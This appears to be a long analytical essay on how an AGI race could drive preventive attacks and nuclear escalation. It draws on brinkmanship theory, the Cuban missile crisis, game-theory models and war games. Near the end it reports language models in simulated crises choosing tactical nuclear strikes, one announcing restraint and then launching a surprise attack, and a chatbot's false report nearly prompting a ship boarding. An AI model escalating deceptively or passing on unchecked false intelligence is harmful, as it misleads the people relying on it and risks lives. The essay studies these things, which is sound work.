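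The attacks are weaker evidence that bombing could stop an AI programme. Iran hit sites that provided ordinary cloud services, and there is no sign that the attacks slowed American AI development. Iran was already at war and wanted to punish American companies and the countries that hosted them, so the attacks were closer to coercion than to prevention.

The sites were also outside the United States. The Modern War Institute article notes that America and China keep most of their data centres at home, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. Balents is less reassured, because more than 300 data centres are clustered in northern Virginia, near the Pentagon. They would be easy to find, but an attack on them would be an attack on the American homeland.

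### A scenario: China quarantines Taiwan during an AI race

The following scenario is invented, not a forecast. After the conflict begins, it has to escalate six times before anyone uses a nuclear weapon. If the two governments had an even chance of stopping at each step, about one such crisis in 64 would become nuclear. The real chances would not be equal, and stopping would probably become harder once people had died.

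In one hypothetical scenario, American laboratories have automated most of their AI research, and Chinese intelligence expects the American lead to become permanent within a year. The laboratories rely on chips from Taiwan. Beijing announces a quarantine rather than asking for talks or restricting its exports of rare minerals. Its coast guard will inspect ships bound for Taiwan and stop exports of advanced chips. Beijing avoids the word "blockade" because a blockade is traditionally an act of war. Kennedy called his naval operation around Cuba a quarantine for the same reason.

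Inspecting ships would do little to stop chip exports, because chips are light and mostly leave Taiwan by air. But Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and has in recent years stored less than two weeks' supply of natural gas. China could shut down the chip factories by turning back gas tankers, but this would also cause blackouts for 23 million people. Taiwan could accept inspections while the governments negotiate, although this would concede some Chinese authority over its trade. Beijing could settle for that concession and let the tankers through.

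The United States decides that it cannot let China control the American supply of chips, and sends warships to escort the tankers. It could reduce the danger by escorting only food and fuel and negotiating over chips. China could let the convoy pass and announce that Chinese officials had approved the cargo.

Chinese coast guard ships try to block the convoy instead. One of them collides with an American destroyer and sinks, killing thirty sailors. Neither government wanted this, and they could still treat it as an accident. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. China released the American crew after 11 days, once Washington had sent a carefully worded letter of regret. An AI race would make such patience harder, because the laboratories would keep working during the talks. Beijing might suspect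 the Americans of dragging out the talks while their AI improved.

After the funerals, Beijing orders its navy to turn back all ships, and the quarantine becomes a blockade. American hackers disable the network used to direct the Chinese fleet, without realising that it also carries orders to missile units. Chinese commanders fear an attack on their nuclear forces and move mobile launchers out of their bases. This looks to American analysts like preparation for a launch. Washington could restore the network and explain what it had meant to disable. Beijing could say that it moved the launchers only to protect them, and leave the rest in their bases.

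If neither does so, Chinese generals may want to blind the American satellites and strike the air bases on the Japanese island of Okinawa. Attacking only the satellites would kill nobody, but some of them also provide warning of a nuclear attack. Striking Okinawa would bring Japan into the war. Japan could try to stay out by refusing to let American aircraft fly combat missions from its territory, which would force the United States to fight from further away or negotiate.

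Once Chinese missiles have hit Okinawa, American commanders want to attack the launchers on the Chinese mainland. Someone suggests also attacking the data centres that train China's best models, since the two countries are already at war. The president could refuse both and limit the attacks to forces at sea. Beijing could offer to end the blockade if the American fleet withdrew and Washington agreed to talks about AI, which would let both governments claim they had gained something from the fighting.

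Suppose the president approves the strikes on the mainland. Some Chinese missiles, such as the DF-26, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so the Americans may destroy nuclear weapons while trying to protect Okinawa. Chinese leaders would then have to decide whether to use the rest before they lost them too. They could wait if they expected some of their submarines and other launchers to survive.

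## How does brinkmanship work, and what does AI change in a crisis?

In the Taiwan scenario, each government kept taking steps that made nuclear war more likely, though neither chose it. Governments sometimes raise this danger on purpose, hoping the rival will back down first.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling pointed out that a government can threaten to run a risk of war instead of threatening to start one. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". A sane leader would never choose nuclear war but might accept a 2% chance of one to avoid a serious defeat.

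In a later book, *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling compared the two sides to mountaineers roped together near a cliff. One climber can't frighten the other by threatening to jump, but she can by moving down towards the edge. Schelling imagined the brink as a curved slope where the ground gets steeper and looser, so either climber might slip and neither knows which step will be fatal. The other climber may then give way just to make her stop.

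Brinkmanship only works if the danger is partly outside the leader's control. A rival would have little to fear from a naval confrontation if the leader could always stop it from escalating. The danger comes from things like a nervous captain, a false radar reading or a late message. The leader must also be able to reduce the danger once the rival gives in, or the rival would gain nothing by doing so.

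### How much risk is worth running?

Whether a leader should stand firm depends on what is at stake and how bad a disaster would be. Count conceding as zero. Let V be how much better it is to prevail than to concede, and D how much worse a disaster is than conceding. If standing firm leads to disaster with probability q, and otherwise makes the rival give in, it is worth

(1 − q) × V − q × D.

This is better than conceding whenever

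q < V / (V + D).

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, used much the same reasoning in his 1959 lectures on blackmail. He called the threshold the "critical risk".

Suppose two governments are quarrelling over a reef, with V at 10 and D at 90. The threshold is 10/100, so each should stand firm only if the risk of disaster is below 10%. Now suppose they are quarrelling over the supply of AI chips, and one leader believes that conceding would mean permanent inferiority. If that belief raises V to 60, the threshold becomes 60/150, and the leader would accept any risk of disaster below 40%.

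Even this may understate the effect, because when conceding gets worse, disaster also becomes less bad by comparison. If conceding became worse by 50 and nothing else changed, D would fall to 40 and the threshold would be 60%.

On the other hand, the formula assumes that the rival gives in unless disaster comes first. If the rival had only an even chance of giving in when disaster was avoided, and the leader would otherwise have to concede, only half of V would count. With D at 90, the threshold would fall from 40% to 25% in the quarrel over chips, and from 10% to about 5% in the quarrel over the reef.

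A crisis usually involves several risky steps. If each has a 5% chance of ending in disaster, five steps together have about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵). A leader willing to accept at most a 10% chance of disaster would refuse that gamble if it came all at once. But the steps come one at a time, and a leader who has survived four may think that one more will make the rival give in, so the fifth looks as acceptable as the first. A leader who planned ahead would stop after two steps with a 10% limit, but could take nine with a 40% limit.

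### Resolve and military power

Both leaders in a crisis have such a threshold, and neither knows the other's. Powell built formal models of this contest in the late 1980s. In these models, two states take turns either giving in or raising the risk of disaster a little. The more risk a state is willing to run, the greater its resolve. If both states knew each other's resolve, the less resolute one would give in at once. A crisis can go on because each hopes the other is less resolute.

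Powell found that the more resolute state does not always win. A government willing to run a 30% risk may give in early if it wrongly thinks its rival would run a 50% risk. Leaders therefore have a reason to look more reckless than they are.

Those models left out military strength. In a 2015 article, Powell added it by letting a state choose how much force to use. More force improves the state's chances in the dispute but raises the risk of escalation.

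Suppose a navy could send either a small escort or a large fleet into a disputed strait. The escort carries a 5% risk of disaster and, if disaster is avoided, a 50% chance of winning the dispute. The fleet carries a 15% risk of disaster and an 80% chance of winning if disaster is avoided. If the value of winning (V) is 10 and the harm from disaster (D) is 90, sending the escort is slightly better than conceding and sending the fleet is much worse. If V rises to 60 and D stays the same, the fleet becomes the best choice, with an expected value of about 27 compared with 24 for the escort. Higher stakes can therefore make leaders use more force as well as tolerate more risk.

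A weaker state can respond by making force more dangerous to use. It might hand nuclear weapons to field commanders when an invasion begins. The invader could then use its larger army only by accepting a much greater chance of nuclear war.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy feared that accepting the missiles would invite Soviet pressure elsewhere, especially on West Berlin. He kept the discovery secret for six days while his advisers argued. On the first day most of them favoured an air strike, but Kennedy chose a naval quarantine, which gave Khrushchev a chance to turn his ships around.

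Both leaders tried to control the pace of the crisis. Khrushchev ordered most of his ships to stop or turn back before they reached the American quarantine line. Kennedy let a Soviet tanker through, and the first ship his navy boarded was the *Marucla*, a Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter. Boarding it tested the quarantine with less danger of a fight than stopping a Soviet ship.

But much of the danger came from events that neither leader had ordered. On 27 October an American U-2 spy plane, collecting air samples near the North Pole to monitor Soviet nuclear tests, strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. The American fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles because their unit was on alert. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

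On the same day, Soviet troops shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Soviet generals on the island had given the order without Moscow's approval. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed earlier in the week to bomb the battery responsible if this happened, but Kennedy decided to wait.

American destroyers dropped small practice charges near a Soviet submarine, B-59, to make it surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo, and the submarine's crew had lost contact with Moscow. By one officer's account, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready before Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, helped calm him. Other accounts suggest the danger was smaller.

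The political scientist Scott Sagan collected further accidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). On the night of 25 October, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, a wiring fault set off the wrong alarm, and nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off before an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

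On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

The shared danger pushed both leaders towards a deal, as Schelling's theory predicts. But Kennedy probably had not calculated the risk and found it acceptable. If he had knowingly run a risk of between one in three and one in two, the formula would imply that removing the missiles mattered to him between half as much and just as much as avoiding a nuclear war. He more likely realised how dangerous the crisis was only as it went on, or gave those odds loosely afterwards.

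He also lacked important facts. American intelligence greatly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba and did not know that they had around a hundred short-range nuclear warheads. Officials who recommended an invasion therefore could not properly estimate its risk.

### Higher stakes and less time

If leaders believed that AI would decide their country's future, they would accept more risk than they would in a dispute over a reef. If only one side believes this and its rival knows it, the crisis need not become more dangerous, because the rival will probably give in early. The danger is greatest when both governments fear permanent inferiority, or when one does and the other thinks it is bluffing.

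AI may also make concessions harder to offer. Kennedy could agree to remove American missiles from Turkey in his deal with Khrushchev with little military loss, because they were already obsolete. A government that thought a few months of AI progress would be decisive might regard any concession on chips or computing power as a step towards defeat.

Time mattered as much as compromise in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If Kennedy had needed to respond within hours of seeing the photographs of Soviet missiles, he would probably have chosen from plans the armed forces had ready, and his advisers initially preferred an air strike. Brundage argues that in past crises leaders had at least some time to communicate, work out what the other side intended and make deliberate choices. He thinks AI could take away much of that time.

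Haste would raise the risk of each step. If it doubled the chance of disaster per step from 5% to 10%, the total risk over five steps would rise from about 23% to about 41%. That exceeds even the 40% threshold of the leader who feared permanent inferiority.

### Flash wars

In the extreme case, which Brundage calls a flash war, automated systems react to one another and do serious damage before people can understand the situation or stop it. He takes the name from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when computer trading helped send American share prices down by several percent within minutes. Prices began to recover after an automatic safeguard at a futures exchange paused trading in an important contract for five seconds, but no higher authority could impose such a pause on two hostile navies.

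Suppose American and Chinese drone boats patrol the same strait. The American boats automatically jam any radar that locks onto them. The Chinese software treats jamming as preparation for an attack and sends armed drones closer. The American boats then fire on any armed drone that comes within range. The officers who approved each rule would see it as defensive, but together the rules could start a battle in less than a minute, and each government might first learn of the fighting from reports of its own losses.

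Brundage includes cases in which people still give the orders but rely too heavily on AI recommendations. He also warns that hotlines may be too slow unless governments prepare for such a crisis, and that AI systems may not fear escalation the way people do.

A leader might still choose automation because it makes a threat more believable. A government could announce that its drones would fire on any ship that crossed a certain line, whatever its officials wanted at the time. The rival would then have to decide whether to start the fighting. But if both governments did this and their lines overlapped, neither might be able to stop a clash. When the U-2 was shot down over Cuba, Kennedy could set aside his earlier plan to bomb the missile battery responsible, whereas a system programmed to retaliate would have carried it out.

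Flash war is still a forecast, and a clash between drone boats might not become a larger war. Both governments could treat it as an accident, particularly if nobody had died. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. If their governments keep to this, a flash war could not become nuclear without human approval. But the people deciding might have only minutes, and they might already have lost ships or satellites.

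### Misjudging a rival

In brinkmanship, each side has to guess which of them will give in. Suppose both leaders face the 60-point stake, and each thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will give in if disaster doesn't come first. They can't both be right, but each would be justified in accepting up to about a 35% risk of disaster on that estimate, compared with only 25% at even odds. Shared overconfidence could therefore keep both in a crisis that at least one should have left.

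AI makes this mistake more likely because governments can't see or count a rival's AI capabilities the way they can count missiles. In her chapter of the volume she produced with colleagues, Sarah Kreps links this to the security dilemma, described by the political scientist Robert Jervis. One state's efforts to protect itself can frighten another that can't tell whether they are defensive. The frightened state builds up its own forces, which alarms the first. Kreps adds that private companies now lead much of the most advanced AI work, so a company's misstep in competing with its rivals could cause escalation that no government had planned.

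A hidden capability can make a crisis more dangerous without deterring anyone. The Soviet warheads in Cuba could not discourage an American invasion, because the Americans did not know about them, but they could have turned an invasion into a nuclear war. A secret AI cyberweapon might have the same effect. A rival unaware of it would take steps it would otherwise avoid, and might panic when its communications failed.

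### Relying on machine analysis

Leaders in a crisis depend on reports that other people have gathered, translated and summarised. AI can do much of this work faster, but it may also introduce errors that leaders cannot see. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI could give leaders false confidence in the information behind nuclear decisions. It recommends that governments examine conventional sensors and intelligence systems as well as the systems that directly control nuclear weapons. A promise to keep a human in charge of launching missiles does little good if that person has been misled about what is happening.

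AI used in this way could also be easier to deceive. If a system draws on public sources, a third country that wanted the United States and China to clash could plant false shipping records or photographs in them. Analysts have always faced planted evidence, but a system that merged hundreds of sources into one confidently worded paragraph could make it harder to spot. Researchers have also tested how language models behave in simulated crises, and some of the results are worrying.

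### Could AI calm a crisis?

Kreps, by contrast, thinks most crises escalate because governments misread each other, and that AGI could help them misread each other less often. A well-designed system could simulate how a blockade would affect politics in the target country, how sanctions would hurt the economy of the state imposing them, or how fighting between allies might draw in their patrons. It would warn leaders about consequences they had missed, but would have no role in choosing targets or controlling weapons.

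Governments and companies would build their own forecasting systems and agree voluntarily on how to test them and present their results. Kreps does not expect the United Nations to run such a system. If American and Chinese systems made similar forecasts, the two governments might at least agree about what a particular move was likely to cause. Kreps thinks uniformity would be useful here, though people often complain that AI makes writing and art more uniform.

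If two governments agreed on a forecast of who would win a confrontation, they would have less reason to go through with it, which could prevent some crises. In 1962, a good simulation might have shown Kennedy that an invasion of Cuba would be disastrous if the Soviet troops there had nuclear weapons, even though nobody in Washington knew that they did.

A simulation of a rival's decisions needs to include its leaders' resolve, meaning how much risk they would accept. This is harder to estimate because those leaders have a strong reason to exaggerate it. A forecast can also encourage brinkmanship. If a system estimated the danger of sending a convoy at 2% when it was really 10%, a cautious president might send one that he would otherwise have kept in port.

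AI systems sometimes produce false statements, known as hallucinations. Kreps thinks these are becoming rarer but could cause unintended escalation if officials trusted them and passed them through several stages of a decision. She wants armed forces to test their systems and agree in advance how to handle known faults, much as they keep maintenance records for aircraft. Her chapter came out in September 2025, and the following spring a false AI-assisted report passed through several stages of an American military decision.

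### The Chinese ship and the false intelligence report

During the war with Iran, a false intelligence report led American forces to believe that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and they prepared to intercept it. CNN first reported this on 18 September 2026, in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

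An analyst at Special Operations Command had prepared the report with AI, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). The analyst gave a chatbot some intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

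Commanders treated the report as reliable. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air.

Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the intelligence more closely and discovered that the analyst had used an AI chatbot that had got the cargo wrong. They called off the operation. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that nothing had yet happened at sea and that the ship continued its voyage. The Jerusalem Post credits a Special Operations Command analyst with finding the error, but it probably misread CNN's story, since the other accounts credit officials.

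The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN when the story broke. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, gave no immediate answer, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

The story therefore rests on four anonymous sources. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying and did not specify where it was going. It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial or a government chatbot, though a former senior official told CNN that the two are not necessarily very different. One source called the report "entirely false", which the cancellation of the operation supports. The same source said it "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted.

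The sources also told CNN that similar errors had happened before. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that different parts of the American military and intelligence services use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for checking what the systems produce. The Pentagon has been pressing its staff to use AI more. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading AI models.

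Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, later asked inspectors general, the officials who audit government departments, to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that their letter also mentioned an American strike in Minab, Iran, for which an AI targeting system reportedly used outdated geographical data. IANS cautions that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

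Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that people were supervising the AI throughout. The analyst chose the question, read the answer and sent out the report, and commanders prepared the operation. Supervision eventually stopped the operation, but only after several people had accepted the mistake.

The format of the report may have made the mistake harder to catch. In September 1983 a Soviet computer system warned that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because the system was new and he did not fully trust it. The commanders in 2026 had less reason for suspicion, because the report looked like ordinary human analysis.

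The error could have distorted the calculation that brinkmanship depends on, even though neither government was practising brinkmanship here, since Washington was not trying to frighten Beijing into conceding anything. Officials who believed they were stopping nuclear weapons parts would have judged V to be large and accepted a substantial risk. If the cargo was harmless, the boarding gained them nothing and was not worth any risk. Chinese leaders who knew it was harmless might have seen the boarding as a deliberate provocation.

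Even so, the boarding would probably not have led to war by itself. In 1993 American intelligence wrongly concluded that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed the ship, and China protested angrily. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals. The United States refused to apologise, and the incident caused lasting resentment in China but no fighting.

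China's navy is much stronger than it was in 1993, and the United States was already fighting a war in the region in 2026, so a boarding could have gone worse. The *Yinhe* dispute also lasted weeks, which gave the two governments time to arrange a search that both could accept. In 2026, American aircraft had taken off before officials discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

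## What have models, war games and simulated crises found?

No state has yet faced a rival on the verge of AGI, so researchers study invented versions of that situation. Some model the AI race as a mathematical game with a few choices and work out what rational governments would do. Others put officials and experts through an imaginary crisis, or have language models play the leaders. This evidence is weaker than what governments have done in real crises, but it deals directly with AI or with how AI systems behave.

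### A race in which nobody can attack

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), presents one of the simplest models. Two equal countries each make a single, simultaneous choice to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by spending less on safety. Exactly one gets AGI first and receives a benefit, A. The other receives a smaller benefit, B, from adopting the technology later.

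If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which stands for dangers such as AI escaping human control, new weapons of mass destruction and conflict between great powers.

As a made-up example, suppose A is 100, B is 40, x is 20% and c is 10. A country that accelerates alone can expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 − 10, or 78. The table gives the expected result for each combination of choices, with Country 1's result first.

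| | Country 2 keeps a normal pace | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 keeps a normal pace** | 70, 70 | 42, 78 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 78, 42 | 60, 60 |

Country 1 does better by accelerating whatever Country 2 does, because 78 is more than 70 and 60 is more than 42. The same is true for Country 2. Both therefore accelerate and get 60, although they could have had 70 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises in the model whenever

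(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

Here the left side is 0.3 × 60, or 18, which is more than the cost of 10.

If c were 30, a country that accelerated alone would get only 58, so neither would want to accelerate first. But each would still accelerate if it expected the other to, since that would bring 40 instead of 22. With these payoffs, a country should keep the normal pace only if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same.

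This result depends on the assumption that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country can't make the world safer by being careful once its rival has accelerated. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a different assumption could change the game. For example, if one careless programme lowered everyone's payoff by 30 and two lowered it by 60, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival accelerated, because it would get 22 instead of 10.

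The report also considers a race over many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and both countries earn something from ordinary AI progress until it does. If each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, holding back is stable only if the normal pace earns sufficiently more per round than accelerating. With the numbers in the table, it would have to earn about 0.9 more if the chance of AGI arriving in each round were 10%, and 8 more if the chance were 50%, so restraint is harder to sustain when AGI seems close. Restraint may not be stable if faster development is also more profitable before AGI arrives, as many AI companies probably believe it is. The countries could also threaten to accelerate permanently if either one cheated, but that helps only if they can detect cheating.

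Neither country can attack in this model. War enters only as part of c, so it hurts both sides equally and nobody decides to start it. The two countries are also equally capable, so the model has no declining state whose fears could drive a preventive war.

Suppose Country 2 has accelerated and Country 1 is too weak to catch up by doing the same. Country 1 has a 20% chance of being first whether or not it accelerates, so its expected payoff is 42. If a successful attack would force Country 2 back to a normal pace and restore even odds, Country 1's expected payoff would rise to 70, before subtracting its losses from the attack. It should attack if those losses are below 28. A country that could keep up by accelerating would gain less from attacking, because its expected payoff would already be 60.

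If the weaker country would lose 1,000 on the same scale in a nuclear war, a 3% risk of that war would be enough to make attacking a mistake.

### A race in which sabotage is a choice

Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), does include attacks. It models the race between the United States and China, beginning with another prisoner's dilemma. The two economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but the model's dominant result is that they sabotage each other.

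A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose sabotage lowers the saboteur's growth by 1 unit and the victim's by 4, and each government values its lead over the other as much as its own growth. A government that sabotages its rival loses 1 unit of growth but gains 3 units relative to the rival, for a net gain of 2, whether or not the rival does the same. If both do it, however, each loses 5 units of growth and neither gains a lead.

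Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that might follow from AGI. Each addition makes the competition less stable, even repeated play. Repeated play can make cooperation easier because countries can punish cheating later, but only if the game is likely to last long enough for the punishment to matter, and a race for AGI may not. Root finds that cooperation to stop the technology spreading becomes possible once the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its developers intended.

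A model like this can explain why two governments that both wanted growth might still damage each other's industries, much as MAIM's supporters expect, but it is a poor guide to how likely they are to do so. The United States and China have spied on each other's technology for years, but neither is publicly known to have wrecked one of the other's leading AI projects. Sabotage may be riskier than in the simple example, or leaders may not yet believe AGI is close enough to justify it.

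### Could both countries prefer to stop?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is not a prisoner's dilemma, because even the winner would be in great danger. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. But they say that country's rivals might go to war to stop it, it might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat any army, and the few people in charge of the system could use it to take over the country.

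In one illustrative model, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. This is called a trust dilemma, because each country would rather hold back as long as it expects its rival to do the same.

On these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect. But if racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the required chance would rise to 50%, and if it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. The argument therefore depends on convincing leaders that winning would be almost as bad as losing.

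Another of their examples shows how hard that could be. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that thinks only of its own survival will then build the system. It would prefer to wait only if inspections brought the chance of China building one below 10%.

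Katzke and Futerman expect a race to tempt states into limited attacks, but the players in their game can't attack. The game includes the danger of war only by lowering the value of racing. We therefore can't use it to predict whether a country that caught its rival cheating would join the race or bomb the rival's data centres, or whether the threat of bombing would discourage cheating.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a loss of control would have to be for a moratorium to serve each country's own interests. In their model, each country either pauses, which makes its AI completely safe, or races, which makes it more likely to win but brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. They base the 15% loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

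They count a safe victory as 1 and a catastrophe as −C. If the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0. Suppose the two countries are equally capable and fairly sure that superintelligence can be built. The paper's formulas then give two thresholds for C:

- If C is below about 1.6, both countries race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each wants to do whatever the other does, so trust decides the outcome.
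- If C is above about 8.9, each country pauses even if its rival races.

The thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2 if the countries are less certain that superintelligence is possible, because racing is then less likely to settle who wins. They also fall if the loser would keep some of the benefits.

The situation changes if one country is ahead. Suppose the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both made the same choice, and C is 2. The leader would pause whatever its rival did, because it would probably win without taking risks. The rival would race whatever the leader did, because racing would give it the best chance of winning. With the leader pausing and its rival racing, the leader's chance of winning would fall from 88% to 62%.

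In this model, neither country can sabotage the other's programme, though a real government in the leader's position would probably consider it. The paper uses "preemption" to mean both countries racing, not an attack. Adding attacks to the model could make a pause more stable, because the leader could punish cheating, but it could also make a pause more dangerous, because a government might attack over cheating that had not happened.

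The model also assumes, generously, that a country that pauses can still win and that whatever it builds carries no risk. Pausing would be much less attractive if years of extra caution reduced the danger only slightly.

Roussel and colleagues think governments may be moving towards the conditions for a moratorium, because concern about losing control has grown. They cite open letters, new government institutes for AI safety, and a poll in which 64% of Americans said superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe. This is good evidence about American public opinion, but the result depends on what value of C an American president or the Chinese leadership would choose, which this evidence doesn't show.

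### What people did in war games

Players in a war game can do things that the designer of a mathematical model may not have thought of. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the AI race, teams play AI companies and governments, including those of the United States and China. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games over four years.

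Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that the companies in the game usually ended up racing each other. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers said this concern had grown over time.

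People playing governments sometimes choose the preventive attack that most of the formal models leave out. But the study does not measure how often they do, and the players knew they were in a game about an AI race. The study also relies on what the organisers noticed and remembered, and dramatic games are easier to remember.

Organisers also influence the results more directly. Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator then told the players that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The American team's choice is some evidence of how people in their position might think. But the moderator decided that the ban raised the risk of invasion, so that outcome is not evidence of what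 Beijing would do.

RAND's Day After AGI exercises concentrate on decisions inside the American government. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in one scenario, participants who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first recommended a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants also disagreed about how much time they had to act, partly because they defined AGI differently.

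All the players had the same scenario, so this fits Mueller's point that leaders will act on what they expect AI to do. It is less clear that belief in a first-mover advantage caused the aggression, since people who already favoured a hard line towards China may also have been more inclined to believe in that advantage.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a different simulated crisis. The players acted as the president's most senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped human control. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was responsible. A real government might face the same problem after a secret attack on its data centres. If it blamed a rival for something nobody had ordered and retaliated, it could start a war.

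Neither RAND exercise can show how Chinese leaders would behave, because the players were advising an American president. The players also faced no real consequences, and a former official who recommends a strike in a game might be more careful if millions of lives depended on the decision. War games are most useful for finding out what people worry about, which options they overlook and what information they ask for.

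### Language models in charge of states

Language models cost much less than former officials and can run continuously, so researchers can use them to simulate the same crisis many times. In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) used five language models that are now long out of date. Each model ran simulations of eight invented countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

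*The Prompt War* (2025), by Maxim Chupilkin, tested individual decisions instead. It described 640 possible military interventions to a language model and asked it 100 times whether to go ahead with each one. Strong public support and a high chance of success increased the model's support for intervention the most. Deaths, economic damage and foreign condemnation had about half as much effect. A closing window of opportunity, which is the core of the case for preventive war, made a clear difference only in combination with other factors.

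In a much longer experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) found that time pressure could matter a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, based on Kahn's escalation ladder, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell.

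Both sides made nuclear threats or put forces on alert in 95% of the games. This figure doesn't count the use of nuclear weapons. Each model went further at the following rates.

| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

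The last column covers three cases of all-out war. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the accident rule escalated a lesser attack or threat. So the models readily used tactical nuclear weapons but almost never chose all-out war.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a fixed deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of its games against other models. In one of these games, it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on the 19th and described it as "strictly limited to military targets". Its opponent, Gemini, had identified that GPT-5.2 rarely carried out its threats, and did not predict a nuclear attack.

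A state that expects to be overtaken also faces a kind of deadline, so this may be the experiment's most relevant result. But the game ended after the last turn, so a losing model faced few of the consequences of a nuclear attack that a real government would have to live with. Payne also notes that the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

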